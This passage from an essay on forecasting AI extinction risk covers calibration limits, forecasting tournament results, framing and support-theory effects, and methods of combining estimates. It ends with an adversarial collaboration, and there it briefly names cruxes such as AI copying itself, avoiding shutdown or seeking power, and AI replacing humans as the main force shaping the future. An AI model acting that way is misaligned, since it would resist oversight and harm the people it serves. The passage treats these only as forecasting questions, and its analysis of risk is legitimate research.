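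These enormous numbers depend on the study design. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect them equally wherever they agreed, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. If every question also had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A large project could therefore identify who overestimates the probability of ordinary rare events.

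The events would also have to be reasonably independent. A thousand questions about wars, epidemics and financial crashes in the same decade might nearly all resolve "no" because the great powers stayed at peace, and they would then be much less informative than a thousand independent questions.

No forecasting project is large enough to test calibration on extinction itself, because humanity has only one future and any record a person can consult contains no human extinctions. Survival is only weak evidence that a low estimate was right. Forecasters can at most show that they are well calibrated on other questions and give some reason to think the skill carries over to extinction.

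### What follows from not knowing

Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving numbers for unique events. People are "very unlikely" to reach Pluto by 2050 and also "very unlikely" to reach the Andromeda galaxy, but numbers would show the huge difference between the two probabilities. The number need not indicate how much the speaker knows. The probability of heads is 50% for a fair coin and also for a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction. People can ask separately how much evidence lies behind an estimate.

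Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with this. They object to such numbers for AI extinction in particular, and to governments using them. They mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. They take the story as evidence that officials misread numbers, but it is at least as good a reason to ask for numbers, because without the 15% nobody would have noticed how differently people use the word "optimist".

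Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusion, that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, is harder to defend. A reader of their essay replied that anyone who can't estimate a risk can't be confident that a policy would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor can still argue, as they do, that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit other people's freedom, because that argument is about legitimacy and doesn't require an estimate of the risk. But they do need an estimate to claim that restrictions would likely increase the risk.

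One proposal is to choose policies that would be worthwhile whether the risk from AI is negligible or high. Better pandemic surveillance probably qualifies. A permanent ban on advanced AI would not be worthwhile if the risk were negligible, and doing nothing would be a mistake if the risk were high.

Another reader pointed out that even a well-calibrated estimate can mislead policymakers, who need to know the risk without the effort they are considering. If we were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of extinction from asteroids would be close to zero, but it would be foolish to disband the deflection programme for that reason. For AI, the risk without safety work is hard to define, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making a product people will buy. Hubinger's 10% is hard to interpret for the same reason if it applies only to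 a future without proper safeguards, since nobody has specified how much of today's safety work that future includes.

### The 2022 forecasts three years later

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had resolved, covering subjects such as AI benchmarks, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

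Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual results on three benchmarks (competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and questions about long texts) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
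| MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU benchmark | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If these four tests were independent, we could multiply the ratios in the last column, and the results would favour the experts' view of AI progress by 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, and if they amount to a single test, the results favour the experts by only about 3 to 1. The right figure is presumably somewhere in between. This evidence is about the speed of AI progress, and it bears on the danger only indirectly, because the superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction partly because they doubted that AGI would arrive soon.

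The experts may also expect too much of new technology in general. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. The same optimism would have made the experts' forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

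The institute found that the correlations between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of existential risk were all close to zero. So neither sceptics nor those who are worried can claim that better forecasters share their view. But 38 questions, several of them closely related, are too small a test to show that accuracy is irrelevant to long-range forecasting.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Such rules do well on slow-moving quantities and unlikely events that don't occur, which many of the questions concerned. But a method with an excellent record on ordinary questions can still be useless for predicting extinction. The no-change rule, for example, would always predict that humanity survives, and it would be right every year until extinction occurred.

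More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### Percentages, odds and longer lists

Small changes in how a question is asked can greatly change estimates of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Among those who answered in percentages, the median was 5%. Others saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was roughly a million times lower, between 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million (published accounts differ).

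The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so the format may not explain the whole effect. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one commenter thought the examples mattered more. Another attributed the effect to the format, because people usually see percentages in elections and odds in lotteries. They suggested a better test, which would show one group percentages with examples such as death by lightning and another group odds with examples such as a coin toss.

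An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, because most experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That is plausible, but as one commenter replied, an effect far smaller than a factor of a million could still matter enormously. If answering in odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of ten, their median for AI would fall from 0.38% to 0.038%.

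The answer format can distort AI's share of the total risk as well as the size of the AI risk itself. Suppose a respondent believes that AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, nuclear war 1 in 10,000 and a pathogen 1 in 100,000. If the hazards never coincide, AI accounts for about 90% of the risk. If the respondent avoids decimals and answers "1%" for each, AI's share drops to a third.

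Any method that makes people think about remote possibilities may also make them overestimate how likely those possibilities are. The institute's post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes a "Heisenberg effect", in which people normally treat tiny probabilities as zero but give them too much weight once asked about them.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. On this theory, people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

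s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support. Spelling out what a description includes tends to increase its support, because it reminds people of cases they had overlooked or makes those cases easier to imagine. In one of their experiments, participants put the probability that a death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58%. Others gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes. The three categories cover exactly the same deaths, but their probabilities add up to 73%.

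The effect on AI's share can be large. Suppose a forecaster answers three questionnaires about whether AI or something else would be the cause if humanity went extinct, and her knowledge of the world doesn't change between them. In the first, "AI" and "something else" each have a support of 3, so she gives AI 50%. The second replaces "something else" with nuclear war (support of 2), an engineered pandemic (2) and any other cause (1). The alternatives now have a total support of 5, so AI's share falls to 3/8, or 38%. The third keeps "something else" but divides AI into loss of control (2), AI-assisted pathogens (2) and wars that AI starts (1), which raises AI's share to 5/8, or 63%.

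Support theory gives a reason to doubt the AI share from the LEAP panel. Panellists estimated the risk of an AI-related catastrophe and the risk from any cause, so AI was the only hazard in the calculation that they judged separately. If people overlook some possibilities when they judge "any cause", the total will be too low and AI's share too high. The institute could test this by naming nuclear war and pandemics for half of the panel. The theory predicts the opposite of the gap in the 2022 tournament, where the superforecasters' medians for separate hazards added up to less than their total.

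### Combining many opinions into one

The group's estimate depends on how the organisers combine the answers. Suppose five forecasters put the risk of AI-caused extinction at 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 30%. The mean is 8.2%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.54%. This last method converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), takes the fifth root of their product, and converts the result back into a probability.

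The table also shows AI's share of the risk if all other causes together contribute 1% and never coincide with AI. The last column applies the same three methods to the tournament's actual forecasts, pooling superforecasters and experts and leaving out answers of exactly zero. It shows the group's estimate of the yearly risk of extinction from AI divided by its estimate of the yearly risk from any cause.

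| Method | AI risk in the example | AI's share in the example | AI risk ÷ total risk in the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.2% | 89% | 73% |
| Median | 1% | 50% | 45% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.54% | 35% | 40% |

The same forecasts can thus support a claim that AI accounts for nearly three quarters of extinction risk or well under half. The mean gives the higher share because a few forecasters with very high estimates dominate it, and they attribute most of the risk to AI.

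Each method is sensitive to different forecasters. If the most worried of the five raised their estimate from 30% to 90%, the mean would rise to 20% and the median would stay at 1%. If the least worried lowered theirs from 0.001% to 0.00001%, the mean and median would barely move, but the geometric mean of odds would fall by more than half, to 0.22%. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, and seven of the tournament's 163 answers about AI were exactly zero.

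The mean is right for someone who thinks that one of the five is correct but has no idea which. The geometric mean of odds suits someone who thinks each forecaster has part of the evidence. Another advantage of this method is that if everyone learns something that should triple their odds, the group's odds triple too. The median ignores how far out the extreme answers are, which helps if some of them are careless. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on the tournament's resolved questions, the group's median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. But on most of those questions, forecasters disagreed by less than a factor of a thousand, and the choice of method matters much less when the disagreement is smaller.

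### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried forecasters

Even if nobody can score these forecasts, argument might bring them closer together. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The eleven sceptics included nine superforecasters. The eleven concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other people in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

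At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The gap had closed by a fifth in percentage points, but the concerned group's median was still 167 times the sceptics'. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their estimates.

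Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the groups disagree. The institute found that each group could summarise the other's case well, although one commenter noticed that the sceptics left out an important point. The concerned group had begun its own summary by saying that survival requires many things to go right.

The groups also agreed about much of the future, including a roughly 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in everything else, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, while the concerned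 group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

They searched for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or 1.2 points out of 22.7. Evidence that mattered a great deal to one group would often have little effect on the other. Sceptics would learn most from lethal new technologies and from AI systems that seek power harmfully, while the concerned group would learn most from progress in alignment.

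The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer horizon. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The longer horizon explains only part of the agreement, because the question also covered a wider range of outcomes, some of which people would survive. But timing was a large part of the dispute. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450.

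If AI takes over only in 2450, other hazards have more than four centuries to cause a catastrophe first. If Ord's estimates for those hazards held in every century, the chance of reaching 2450 without an existential catastrophe would be about two in three.
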